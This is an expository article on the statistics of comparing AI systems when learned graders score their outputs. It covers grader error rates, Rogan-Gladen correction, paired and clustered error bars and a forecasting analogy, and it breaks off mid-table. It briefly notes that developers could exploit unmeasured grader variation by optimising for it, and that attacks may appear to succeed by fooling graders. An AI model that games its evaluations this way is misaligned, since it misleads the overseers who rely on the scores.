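# Comparing AI systems when the evaluation itself contains learned components

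## How fitted components enter an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation measures how an AI system behaves on a set of tasks or prompts. Developers run evaluations before they release a system, and most of the decisions that follow depend on comparisons, such as whether the new system gives fewer harmful answers than the old one or solves more problems, and by how much. A script can mark multiple-choice answers, but free text is harder to mark, and careful human reading is slow and expensive. Evaluators therefore often use a learned grader, which is a trained model, usually a large language model, that scores or labels the outputs of the systems under evaluation.

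Three parts of an AI evaluation may be fitted to data: the grader, a correction that adjusts the grades for the grader's mistakes, and a statistical model that turns many grades into a ranking. A fitted component can itself be wrong, as when a grader flags harmless answers. It also has estimation error, the gap between the fitted quantity and the value that unlimited data would give. The usual error bar on an evaluation score doesn't account for either kind of error.

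### Comparing two systems on the same items

Suppose two systems, A and B, each answer the same 1,000 risky requests. Careful human labellers would mark 10% of A's answers and 15% of B's as harmful, and these are the true rates. A "positive" is a harmful answer, so a lower score is better.

Imagine first that humans label everything. Each answer scores 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, and a system's score is the average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. A different draw would have given a somewhat different average, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For scores of 0 and 1 with average s over n items, it is

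SE = √( s(1 − s) / n ).

The standard error is about 0.95 percentage points for A and 1.13 for B. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, so A's interval runs from 8.1% to 11.9% if its observed average equals its true rate.

The simplest way to compare the systems is to subtract one average from the other and combine the standard errors as √(SE_A² + SE_B²). The difference is 5 points, its standard error is about 1.5 points, and the interval runs from 2.1 to 7.9. But this ignores the fact that both systems answered the same requests. Say that both gave harmful answers to 60 of them, A alone to 40 and B alone to 90. Subtracting request by request gives +1 ninety times, −1 forty times and 0 for the rest. The average of these paired differences is still 5 points, but its standard error is only 1.1 points and the interval narrows to between 2.8 and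 7.2. Pairing helps whenever the systems tend to fail on the same items, because it removes the shared variation:

Var(paired) = Var(unpaired) − 2 Cov(A, B) / n,

where the covariance measures how far the two systems' scores rise and fall together across items. Miller calls the gain "free" and recommends pairing wherever practicable. The same work contains a warning in the other direction. Where questions come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, they carry less information than their number suggests. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, the standard error that allowed for grouping was three times the naive one.

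Evaluators can judge such a procedure by its coverage and its false-positive rate. Coverage is how often a confidence interval contains the true value over repeated samples, so a 95% interval should have 95% coverage. The false-positive rate, which econometricians call the size of the test, is how often a test finds a difference when there is none. An evaluator who reports a difference whenever the 95% interval excludes zero should have a false-positive rate of 5%. Many evaluators check neither property, and only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics, according to a survey cited in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026).

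### The grader's two kinds of error

All of this arithmetic assumes that the labels are true. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out that existing methods for putting error bars on benchmarks make the same assumption about learned graders, and that it fails. Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity, q1, is the share of truly positive outputs that it labels positive, and specificity, q0, is the share of truly negative outputs that it labels negative. Youden's J is q1 + q0 − 1, which equals 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose labels carry no information.

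The raw score is the average grade with no correction for these mistakes. If θ is the true rate, the expected raw score p has two parts: the positives that the grader catches and the negatives that it wrongly flags. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes this as

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0).

Now give systems A and B a grader with sensitivity 0.8 and specificity 0.9, so that J is 0.7. The expected counts for 1,000 requests are:

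| | Truly harmful | Harmful and flagged | Harmless but flagged | Expected raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100 | 80 | 90 | 17% |
| System B | 150 | 120 | 85 | 20.5% |

More than half of the answers that the grader flags for A are harmless, even though the grader is right about 90% of harmless answers. This happens because harmless answers are much more common than harmful ones. Both raw scores are too high, and the raw gap between the systems is 3.5 points instead of the true 5. The formula rearranges to p = (1 − q0) + Jθ. If the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on both systems, the 1 − q0 term cancels in the subtraction, so the expected raw difference is J times the true one.

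Lee and colleagues show that the raw score overstates the true rate when the true rate is below (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1) and understates it when the true rate is above that threshold, which is one third for this grader. Raw scores will therefore usually be too high in safety tests where harmful answers are rare.

More test items do not correct the bias in the raw difference. With 1,000 requests per system, the unpaired interval for the raw difference is roughly 0.1 to 6.9 points, which includes the true difference of 5. With 10,000, it is roughly 2.4 to 4.6, which does not. As the test grows, the interval narrows around the wrong value, so its coverage of the true difference falls towards zero.

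A test comparing two systems produces more false positives when the grader errs more on one system than on the other. Suppose both systems have a true rate of 10%, but the grader's specificity is 0.9 on A's answers and 0.85 on B's, perhaps because B's writing style misleads the grader. The expected raw scores are then 17% and 21.5%. An ordinary unpaired test on 1,000 requests each would report a difference about 72% of the time, when it should do so only 5% of the time. Arawjo found inflated false positives in simulations of tests run on raw grades, even when the grader agreed well with humans. For several common agreement measures on rating scales, the risk was highest at agreement between 0.80 and 0.90, which is conventionally called almost perfect. On yes-or-no labels, higher agreement lowered the risk but did not remove it.

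Raw scores can even put the wrong system ahead. Fiedler compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, where the correct answers are known. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but raw grades from the grader Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind, with an interval from −17.3 to −7.9. A second grader also reversed the order. Mistral Large's J was about 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Biology was the worse of the two subjects in the main case study, and these are weak graders, so the example is weak evidence of how often reversals happen. The error was smaller in mathematics, where the systems were practically tied but raw grades from both graders showed a gap of about 4 points, with intervals that excluded zero.

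The same danger arises when researchers compare attacks on a system's safeguards. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which checked safety graders against 6,442 human-verified samples, warns that reported attack success may rise only because the attack produces outputs that the grader wrongly flags.

Such effects could easily arise in current evaluations. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the document describing its tests of those systems, reports results on CoBench, an internal test of how well a system diagnoses real engineering problems. A model grades the answers against a rubric. On ExploitGym, which tests whether systems can turn known software flaws into working attacks, the system under evaluation also checks whether each of its successful attacks used the intended flaw. Each system in that comparison therefore has a different grader,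 and we have no particular reason to expect the graders' error rates to match.

The grading threshold also affects comparisons. On harmful requests sent without a system prompt, Anthropic reports a harmless-response rate of 94.67% (± 0.73) for Fable 5.1 and 96.34% (± 0.16) for the earlier Claude Opus 5. It describes the grading as "deliberately conservative" and says that many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. A more lenient rule might well have narrowed the gap, and a margin of error computed from the grades does not account for this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that its policies, graders and datasets also change over time, so readers should generally not compare its scores directly with those in earlier cards.

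### Corrections and ranking models

An evaluator who knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity can solve the raw-score formula for the true rate, a step known as the Rogan–Gladen correction. In practice, the evaluator must estimate both values from a calibration set, a collection of outputs that carry both a human label and the grader's label. The sensitivity estimate is the share of human-labelled positives that the grader also marked positive, and the specificity estimate is the share of human-labelled negatives that it also marked negative.

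This makes the correction a second fitted component. Suppose the calibration set holds 200 harmful and 200 harmless answers, and the grader labels 160 and 180 of them correctly. Its estimated sensitivity is then 0.8 and its estimated specificity 0.9, with standard errors of about 0.028 and 0.021. A true specificity of 0.86 would be compatible with those data, and would put A's expected raw score at 20.6%, almost exactly the score that B gets from a grader with specificity 0.9. So an uncertainty that looks minor in the calibration set is as large as the difference under study. Only more human labels can reduce it, however many test answers are graded. Lee and colleagues therefore include error from both the test set and the calibration set in their confidence intervals.

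The third fitted component appears when evaluators combine many results into one scale. Anthropic tracks its systems with a capability index, adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI, that reduces many benchmark scores to a single number. The index's statistical model comes from item response theory, a family of methods from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and the tests' difficulty together. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 (95% interval 158.20 to 169.00) and Opus 5 scored 160.73 (157.35 to 167.11). Anthropic obtained the intervals by refitting the model 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks.

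Those intervals overlap almost entirely, but the two systems could still differ. An unusual selection of benchmarks may move both scores together, so the paired difference within each refit could vary less than either score alone. The intervals may also be too narrow. For a plain average, recomputing on random 80% subsamples produces only about half the variation that the standard error describes, and something similar may hold for the index. A system's score also depends on the other systems in the fit. Anthropic reruns the whole fit whenever it updates the data, so the scores of old systems shift as new ones are added, although it says these shifts are well within the error bars.

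In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends generalized linear mixed models, a related family that estimates each system's underlying ability while treating question difficulty as random. NIST separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for the wider population are larger because they allow for the choice of questions, so a clear difference between two systems on the benchmark may not be clear in the wider population. In NIST's analysis of 22 language models on three benchmarks, the mixed models often gave tighter intervals for the wider population than simple averaging did. The extra precision comes from additional assumptions about how abilities and difficulties behave, and is reliable only to the extent that those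 assumptions hold.

### The precedent in economic forecasting

Economists met this problem first because the models they compared were themselves fitted. They expect the better of two models of inflation or exchange rates to forecast more accurately, so they compare the models' forecasts, an approach that Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, trace to work by Richard Meese, Kenneth Rogoff and others in the 1980s. But they must estimate each model's parameters before it can forecast. The usual procedure uses R observations to fit the parameters and the next P to test the forecasts. Each forecast error then reflects both the unpredictability of the economy and the estimation error in the parameters. With a fixed amount of data, a larger P gives more evidence about accuracy but leaves fewer observations for estimating the parameters well. In 1996, Kenneth West worked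 out how the estimation error affects the uncertainty of such a comparison.

In an AI evaluation, R corresponds to the number of labelled items used to fit the grader or its correction, and P to the number of graded test items. With 400 calibration answers and 1,000 test requests, the split ratio P/R is 2.5. An evaluator who calibrates a grader once and then grades everything follows what Clark and McCracken call the fixed scheme, whereas some forecasters re-estimate their parameters as each new observation arrives. This mapping is an analogy whose limits need testing. A forecaster is testing the fitted model itself and can eventually score every forecast against actual inflation. In an AI evaluation, the fitted part is often the measuring instrument, and most graded answers never receive a true label.

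## The view that the grader can be taken as fixed

An evaluator can avoid the problem of grader error by defining the target as the share of answers that one particular grader labels harmful, with its version, prompt and settings held constant, rather than the share that people would call harmful. The grader cannot be wrong under that definition, because its labels define the target. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of test items and the randomness in the systems' answers, and ordinary error bars cover both.

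This view has several advantages. Every alternative needs human labels, and the research organisation RAND says in a report on automated grading that the cost and slowness of expert grading constrain the evaluation of language models at scale. A score from a frozen grader is also reproducible. Anyone with the same outputs and the same grader should get nearly the same number, whereas a second panel of human labellers might disagree with the first. The evaluator does not need to assume anything about how the grader errs, or about whether a calibration set resembles the test set. Corrections also add uncertainty, which in the earlier example with 400 calibration answers was as large as the difference between the systems.

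### The Diebold–Mariano test

Economic forecasters have a standard test in the same spirit. Diebold and Mariano (1994), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, proposed a comparison that needs only two series of forecasts and the actual outcomes, however the forecasts came about. The user chooses a loss function L, such as the squared error, which states how bad each miss is. For each period t, the loss difference is d_t = L(e_1t) − L(e_2t), where e_1t and e_2t are the two forecast errors. The test statistic is the average loss difference over its standard error:

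DM = d̄ / SE(d̄).

If the two expected losses are equal, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 counts as a difference at the 5% level. The main assumption is that the mean and variance of the loss differences, and their pattern of correlation between periods, stay constant over time.

The standard error has to allow for that correlation. Forecasts made h periods ahead overlap, so one surprise affects several errors in a row. For n forecasts, the squared standard error is

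SE² = (γ_0 + 2γ_1 + … + 2γ_{h−1}) / n,

where γ_0 is the variance of the loss differences and γ_k their covariance k periods apart. Suppose that over 100 quarters one forecaster's average squared error is higher by 0.30, and the loss differences have a standard deviation of 1.5. If they are independent, the standard error is 0.15 and DM is 2.0, just significant. If the forecasts look two quarters ahead and neighbouring differences have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises to 0.19 and DM drops to 1.6.

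The best theoretical argument for treating the grader as fixed is that the test works with almost any loss function, so an evaluator can use the grader's marks as the losses. The arithmetic is sound, but the justification is weaker than in forecasting. A forecaster chooses a loss function because it reflects how much errors harm the people who use the forecasts. Developers build graders to imitate human judgement, and hardly anyone wants a grader's mistakes to be part of the loss.

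Researchers soon used the test to compare rival economic models, fitting them to the early part of a historical record and forecasting the rest. Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, objected that the test "was not intended for comparing models". Splitting the record wastes data, and Diebold argued that simpler and more convincing methods use the full sample.

In their reply, *Comment*, Hansen and Timmermann agree that the test has little power to show whether a larger model's extra parameters are zero, but defend it for assessing how accurately a model forecasts. They also see forecasts of held-back data as protection against data mining, or searching through many models until one looks good. In their simulations, none of the candidate predictors had any real effect. A search for the best model on the fitting data, with 25 predictors to choose from, found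 a "significant" improvement more than 70% of the time. On new data, the chance of finding one reached 5% only when the search covered 4,845 models with four predictors each.

An evaluator who tries several grading prompts on the same outputs and keeps a favourable one is also data mining. An overfitted forecasting model performs badly on new data, but a grading prompt chosen for its result faces no comparable test. If 25 prompts gave independent results and each had a 5% chance of showing a spurious gap, at least one would do so 72% of the time. Real prompts agree with one another much more than independent ones would, so the true risk is lower, but it is still a good reason to freeze the grader before looking at the comparison.

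Diebold's distinction between comparing forecasts and comparing models also applies to AI evaluations. Lower average loss shows that one set of forecasts was better, but you need a further argument to conclude that the model behind them is closer to the truth. (Giacomini and White later adapted the test to compare whole forecasting methods, including their estimation error.) Similarly, higher grades show that system A's answers suit this grader better than B's, but they don't by themselves show that people would prefer A's answers.

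### Error bars on the grader's score

The closest AI counterpart to the test is the paired comparison that Miller recommends. The average paired difference divided by its standard error is the Diebold–Mariano statistic, with test questions in place of time periods. Forecasters adjust for correlation between neighbouring periods, while Miller adjusts for correlation within groups of related questions:

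SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄),

where s_ic is the score on question i in group c and s̄ the overall average. If the answers in a group always succeed or fail together, the formula in effect counts the group as one observation. On MGSM, a mathematics test that repeats each question in many languages, the adjustment raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

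Miller also splits the variance of a score into two parts:

Var(s̄) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n.

Here x is a system's expected score on a question, which varies with the question's difficulty, and σ² is the variation between repeated answers to the same question. Asking each question K times and averaging the scores divides the σ² part by K, but only adding questions reduces the part that comes from x. Miller advises against lowering a system's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to get steadier scores. Doing so changes the behaviour under test and may turn variation that repetition could have removed into variation that only more questions can reduce.

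Evaluators can use the same framework to decide how large a test to run. In Miller's example, detecting a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time takes about 969 questions. With 198 questions, sampling ten answers to each instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Miller takes the scores as given, so none of these formulas has a separate term for a learned grader. Random inconsistency in the grading would add to σ² and average out. A consistent preference, say for long answers, would become part of x, so repeated sampling could not remove it and the error bar would not reflect it.

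### Official guidance and published comparisons

The most detailed recent guidance is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which public bodies from nine countries and the European Union issued in July. The Network advises evaluators to apply the same scoring criteria and graders to every system and to report standard errors or intervals, which is consistent with the fixed-grader view. But it also advises them to check the grader for bias and to validate its output against human judgements on a representative sample. It does not say how the validation result should enter the error bar. It mentions prediction-powered inference (PPI), which combines grader scores with a small random sample of human labels, only as something evaluators may consider. The guidance mainly covers capability tests. It excludes safeguard tests, including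 automated refusal tests, and tests of how likely a system is to behave in a certain way, so it would not cover a comparison of harmful-answer rates.

The Network built on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on that draft until the end of March 2026 and described the practices as voluntary. A separate NIST statistical report shows that the usual standard error, the standard deviation over √n, gives valid confidence intervals for performance on similar questions but unnecessarily wide ones for performance on the benchmark's own questions. An evaluator who fixes the grader therefore still has to say whether the questions are fixed too.

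In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, part of the government department ISED, proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. Its example is a system that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval from 74% to 89%. A rival's score of 87 may then not be evidence that it is better, because the intervals overlap. (Overlap is a rough guide when both systems answered the same questions, and Miller's paired interval is better.) The institute also wants evaluators to disclose the grader's prompt and version. It warns that a grader counting refusals may make systematic mistakes that skew the result, and recommends that people check some of the outputs. These checks can expose a bias, but the published interval stays the same unless the evaluator recalculates it.

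Published comparisons tend to come closer to the fixed-grader view than to the full guidance. For example, Anthropic's reported harmless-response rates for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 differ by 1.67 points. If the stated margins of 0.73 and 0.16 are 95% intervals and the two errors are independent, the interval for the difference runs from about 0.9 to 2.4 points. If the margins are standard errors, it runs from about 0.2 to 3.1. Either way, the two systems probably differ under this grader. Neither calculation allows for the grader being stricter with one system's style of answer than with the other's.

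The grader must also stay the same between the runs that an evaluator compares. OpenAI cautions that its graders change over time, which rules out many comparisons between its system cards. Even an unchanged model can grade differently from one run to the next. The Network notes that providers may alter how they serve a model and that outputs vary somewhat even at temperature zero, so it recommends keeping full logs of the grading along with the outputs.

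### From the grader's score to human judgement

Treating a gap in grades as a gap in quality can lead to false conclusions. Arawjo measured how often it does by simulating comparisons in which the true scores did not differ, so that every reported difference was false. The simulations covered yes-or-no labels, continuous scores and ratings from 1 to 5. In the main set, Arawjo varied the size of the grader's bias, its random noise, the number of items and the number of human labels. This gave 2,046 scenarios for each statistical test, and Arawjo ran each scenario 200 times. A related analysis compared the false-positive rate with five common measures of agreement between humans and graders.

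On rating scales, the false-positive rate peaked at agreement of 0.80 to 0.90 and returned to the intended 5% only above 0.99. On continuous scores, it rose steadily as the correlation between human and grader increased. On yes-or-no labels, better agreement lowers the rate, but it was still about 37% at a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.81. With graders that had noise but no bias, the rate stayed at 5%, so bias caused the excess false positives.

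These results depend on the kind of bias that Arawjo assumed. The simulated grader gives higher grades for some incidental trait of an answer, such as its length, and that trait can be more common in one condition than in the other. A shift that is equal for both systems cancels when one system's grades are subtracted from the other's, so only the unequal part affects the comparison. This bias can also hide a real improvement. In one synthetic example, instructions to write plainly improved a system's feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but made it shorter. The raw grades showed an average gain of only 0.24 points over 60 simulated datasets, even though their agreement with the human labels was 0.83 in the dataset that Arawjo presents in detail.

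It seems odd that better agreement should make false positives more common. But a test compares the observed gap with the noise around it, and a less noisy grader agrees better with humans while leaving its bias intact. Suppose two systems give equally good answers to each of 100 questions, quality varies between questions with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the grader adds 0.2 points to every answer from B. A paired test then behaves as follows, with agreement measured by the equivalent of quadratic-weighted kappa for continuous scores:

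| Random noise in each grade (standard deviation) | Agreement with humans | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 81% |
| 0.25 | 0.96 | Almost 100% |

Without noise, agreement in this example would be 0.99 and the test would report a difference every time. Agreement well above 0.99 would require a smaller bias, which probably explains why Arawjo's false-positive rate recovers only at that level. A plain correlation is even less informative because it largely ignores constant shifts.

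With yes-or-no labels, bias shows up as wrong labels, which lower kappa, so a high kappa limits how far bias can distort a comparison but doesn't rule distortion out. If half of all answers are truly positive, a kappa of 0.81 means that the grader mislabels about 9.5% of them. Suppose it wrongly marks 6% of A's answers as positive and 3.5% as negative, and does the reverse for B. The raw scores then differ by 5 points although the true rates are equal, and an unpaired test on 500 answers from each system would find a significant difference about 35% of the time.

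Arawjo also found a false positive in real data. Six language models graded 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. Trained human raters gave the topics average scores between 3.06 and 3.15 out of 5, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.47). The models' averaged grades agreed with the human scores at a weighted kappa of 0.66, which researchers conventionally call substantial. But a test on the models' grades showed a clear difference between topics (p = 0.00019), because the models had marked one topic up by 0.15 points and another down by 0.06. Arawjo's corrected test, which uses PPI, found no difference.

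The essays came from students, not competing AI systems, and the six graders, which include GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, are weak by the standards of late 2026. So neither the case nor the simulations measure how large the biases are in current safety evaluations. But the case does show that a difference of a few tenths of a point in a grader's bias between two groups is enough to mislead, even when the rest of the study is done carefully.

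Freezing one grader also conceals how much the result depends on that choice. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that rephrasing the prompt, switching the grader or changing the temperature can reverse a ranking. Standard confidence intervals omit this variation, and their coverage gets worse as the test grows. Suppose that reasonable changes of prompt move the gap between two systems with a standard deviation of 2 points, while sampling error is 1.5 points at 1,000 items. A nominal 95% interval from a single prompt would contain the average gap over all such prompts about 76% of the time. With 10,000 items, this would fall to about 35%. Messing adds that developers can exploit the unmeasured variation by optimising for it instead of for real capability.

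### Claims that a fixed grader supports

The raw-grade tests in Arawjo's simulations correctly detected that the grader favoured one condition. Their results were false positives only when read as claims about the true scores. An evaluator can therefore defend the claim that A scores higher than B on questions like these under a named grader, prompt and version, provided that the questions are a fair sample and the error bar accounts for pairing and grouping.

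Sometimes that statement is enough. If a company blocks every answer that its safety filter flags, the share of answers flagged is the share that users never see, whether or not a careful human would have agreed with the filter. A frozen grader is also useful for screening. A sudden change in a system's score is a good reason to read some of its answers, though the change may turn out to be one of style. The Network recommends automated evaluations for this role, alongside periodic human review.

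A large gap in raw scores can also support a claim about human judgement. With yes-or-no labels, if two systems have equal true rates, the expected gap in their raw scores is at most the difference in the grader's sensitivity between the systems or the difference in its specificity, whichever is larger. So if an evaluator has good evidence that neither difference exceeds 5 points, and the interval for the raw gap lies entirely above 5 points, the true rates differ too. They differ in the same direction as the raw scores if the grader is better than chance. Small gaps need much stronger evidence. For the 1.67-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, sensitivity and specificity would each have to match across the two systems to within about one point. If the grader labelled 95% of harmless answers correctly, showing this for specificity alone would take human labels on about 3,600 harmless answers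 from each system.

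## The view that the grader's error rates should be corrected

An evaluator who wants to know how often people would call a system's answers harmful can measure the grader's errors and remove their effect from the score. Medical researchers have worked this way since 1978, when Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In an AI evaluation, the grader corresponds to the screening test and careful human labelling to the definitive diagnosis. Lee and colleagues want evaluators to correct the scores from language-model graders in the same way. They argue that evaluation procedures have biases of different sizes and directions, so some reported advances may be artefacts of the grading.

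### Solving for the true rate

The correction starts from the shorter form of the raw-score formula, p = (1 − q0) + Jθ. Writing J out as q0 + q1 − 1, where q1 is the grader's sensitivity and q0 its specificity, and solving for the true rate θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

The Rogan–Gladen estimator is the same expression with estimates, marked by hats, in place of the unknown quantities:

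θ̂ = (p̂ + q̂0 − 1) / (q̂0 + q̂1 − 1).

Subtracting 1 − q̂0 removes the flags the grader would raise even if a system gave no harmful answers. Dividing by the estimated J is necessary because each extra point of true harm raises the expected raw score by only J points.

In the running example, sensitivity is 0.8, specificity is 0.9 and J is 0.7. The correction turns system A's expected raw score of 17% into its true rate, (0.17 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.7 = 10%, and system B's 20.5% into its true rate, (0.205 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.7 = 15%.

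In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) apply the correction to a health study in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study had compared the test with a laboratory standard and found a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4% but raises its standard error from 1.5 to 3.7 percentage points.

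About 80% of the corrected figure's variance comes from the specificity estimate. The validation study included only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. If none had, the corrected prevalence would be 5.7%, and if two had, it would be −1%.

### Intervals that count the calibration error

For n test answers, and a calibration set with m1 truly positive and m0 truly negative answers, the large-sample variance of the corrected score is

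Var(θ̂) ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / J².

The first term comes from the choice of test answers, and the other two come from estimating specificity and sensitivity. With 1,000 test answers and a calibration set of 200 harmful and 200 harmless answers, A's corrected score has a standard error of 3.2 points and a 95% interval of about 4% to 16%. Grading an unlimited number of A's answers would lower the standard error only to 2.8 points.

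Rogan and Gladen proposed this variance, but their interval based on it performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Lee and colleagues therefore use a refinement Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel derived in 2014 for disease surveys. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration count, makes a similar adjustment to the test count, and slightly shifts the centre of the interval. A grader that labels 20 of 20 harmless answers correctly then gets an estimated specificity of 21/22 instead of 1, so the interval still allows for some grader error.

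Lee and colleagues tested the corrected interval in simulations, using a grader with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9, 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. They tried 21 true rates from 0 to 1 and repeated each setting 10,000 times. The corrected interval's coverage stayed close to 95% throughout, while the raw score's interval had almost no coverage except at a few true rates. The simulated grader met the method's assumptions, so the simulations don't show how the interval performs when those assumptions fail.

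The same approach works with more than two categories. The evaluator replaces sensitivity and specificity with a table that gives the chance of each grade for each true category, and inverts it. In a small simulation with six grades for conference papers, 250 of 1,000 papers truly belonged in "weak accept". The raw count averaged 312 and the corrected count averaged 264, but the corrected count's standard error was about five times as large. The evaluator needs enough labelled examples of each rare category, or has to merge rare categories.

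### Choosing the calibration answers

In the running example, specificity accounts for 71% of the variance of A's corrected score and sensitivity for less than 2%. This is because harmless answers are nine times as common as harmful ones, so a small error in specificity changes many more labels than an equal error in sensitivity. Labelling more harmless answers would therefore reduce the variance more than labelling more harmful ones.

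Lee and colleagues turn this into a rule for graders that are nearly accurate:

m0 / m1 ≈ (1/p − 1) · √[ (1 − q0) / (1 − q1) ].

The evaluator first labels a small pilot set, for example ten answers of each kind, to get rough error rates. The rule then determines how to divide the remaining labels. For system A, it would split 400 labels into about 310 for harmless answers and 90 for harmful ones, which would reduce the standard error from 3.2 to 2.8 points.

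But people have to label an answer before anyone knows whether it is harmful. If 10% of A's answers are harmful, finding 90 harmful ones takes about 900 labels. A random sample of 400 answers would contain about 40 harmful ones and also give a standard error of 2.8 points, so the rule has no advantage here. It is more useful when the evaluator already has a stock of labelled harmful and harmless answers.

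### Correction compared with human labels alone

An evaluator with a budget of human labels could also ignore the grader, label a random sample of the system's answers and report the average. Lee and colleagues work out when correction has the lower variance, assuming that the evaluator can grade an unlimited number of test answers at no cost. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%. Even then, correction is better only within a range of true rates, which their formula puts at:

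| Sensitivity and specificity | True rates at which correction has the lower variance |
|---|---|
| 85% | None |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% |
| 99% | 1% to 99% |

These conditions are hard to meet in safety tests, where harmful answers are often rare. In the running example, the corrected score is no more precise than human labels at any true rate of harmful answers. For system A alone, 400 human labels would give a standard error of 1.5 points, about half that of the corrected score.

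Lee and colleagues measured seven graders, including Claude Opus 4.6, against human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two anonymous answers. None met the condition, although the stronger graders came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of human preferences, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it, so meeting the condition depends on the task as well as the grader. Chatbot Arena is probably hard because its users often disagree about which answer is better, and a grader cannot match all of them.

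Correction compares better with using human labels alone when the same labels can correct several systems' scores. If an evaluator divided 400 human labels among four systems like A and used only those labels, each system would get 100 labels and a standard error of 3.0 points. If the evaluator instead used all 400 labels to correct all four scores, each corrected score would have a standard error of about 2.8 points. With ten systems, the standard error would rise to 4.7 points with human labels alone but stay at about 2.8 with correction.

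### One calibration set for every system

To reuse a calibration set, the evaluator has to assume that the chance of a flag depends only on whether the answer is truly harmful. The calibration set can then have a very different proportion of harmful answers from the test set, because sensitivity is measured only on harmful answers and specificity only on harmless ones.

Other ways of using the labels do not have this property. In the running example's balanced calibration set, 160 of the 180 flagged answers, or 89%, are harmful. Only 47% of A's flagged answers are harmful, because harmful answers are rarer among A's answers than in the calibration set. An evaluator who assumed that A's flagged and unflagged answers were harmful as often as those in the calibration set would estimate A's rate of harmful answers at about 30%, when it is actually 10%.

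Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations that kept the test set's true rate at 50% and varied the calibration set's from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, while the alternatives, including the basic PPI estimator, were biased whenever the two rates differed.

This approach is well suited to a developer that tests new systems every few weeks. As Fiedler explains, adding a system requires only running the grader on its outputs, with no new human labels. Replacing the grader requires no new labels either, because the developer can run the new grader on answers people have already labelled. PPI, by contrast, generally needs human labels on each system's own answers.

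This assumption is strong, however. Edwards and colleagues recommend estimating sensitivity and specificity separately in each group under comparison, and treat shared values as a special case that applies when the errors do not differ between groups. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an answer's length or style may influence the grader. They suggest sorting answers by such traits, correcting each set separately and then combining the results.

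### The difference between two systems

If A and B share the same error rates, the expected raw difference is J times the true one, so dividing by J restores it:

θA − θB = (pA − pB)/J.

In the running example, dividing −3.5 points by J = 0.7 gives −5 points. Fiedler shows that this division is not specific to the Rogan–Gladen formula. A version of PPI that uses shared calibration must also divide by J to remain unbiased, which makes it algebraically identical to Rogan–Gladen.

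Sharing also removes most of the calibration error from the comparison. Each corrected score has a standard error of 3.2 points, which is large relative to a gap of 5 points. But a mistake in the estimated specificity moves both scores in the same direction, so only its effect on J remains in the difference. With 200 answers of each kind, the 95% interval for J runs from about 0.63 to 0.77, so a raw gap of 3.5 points corresponds to a true gap of between 4.5 and 5.6 points.

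The correction does not make the gap easier to detect, because dividing by J enlarges the difference and its test-set standard error by the same factor. If J is known, the unpaired interval for the raw gap, 0.1 to 6.9 points, becomes 0.1 to 9.9. Shared calibration can correct the size of a gap, but when J is positive it cannot change the order of the systems, because every raw score goes through the same increasing formula. If the grader favours one system, dividing by J also enlarges the error from that bias.

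To change a ranking, the evaluator must estimate error rates for each system separately. Lee and colleagues did this for six older systems on Chatbot Arena, using a random 10% of the human votes for calibration and repeating the split 100 times. They counted how often the estimated order matched the order from all the human votes:

| Grader and calibration share | Correct order from raw grades | Correct order after correction |
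|---|---|---|
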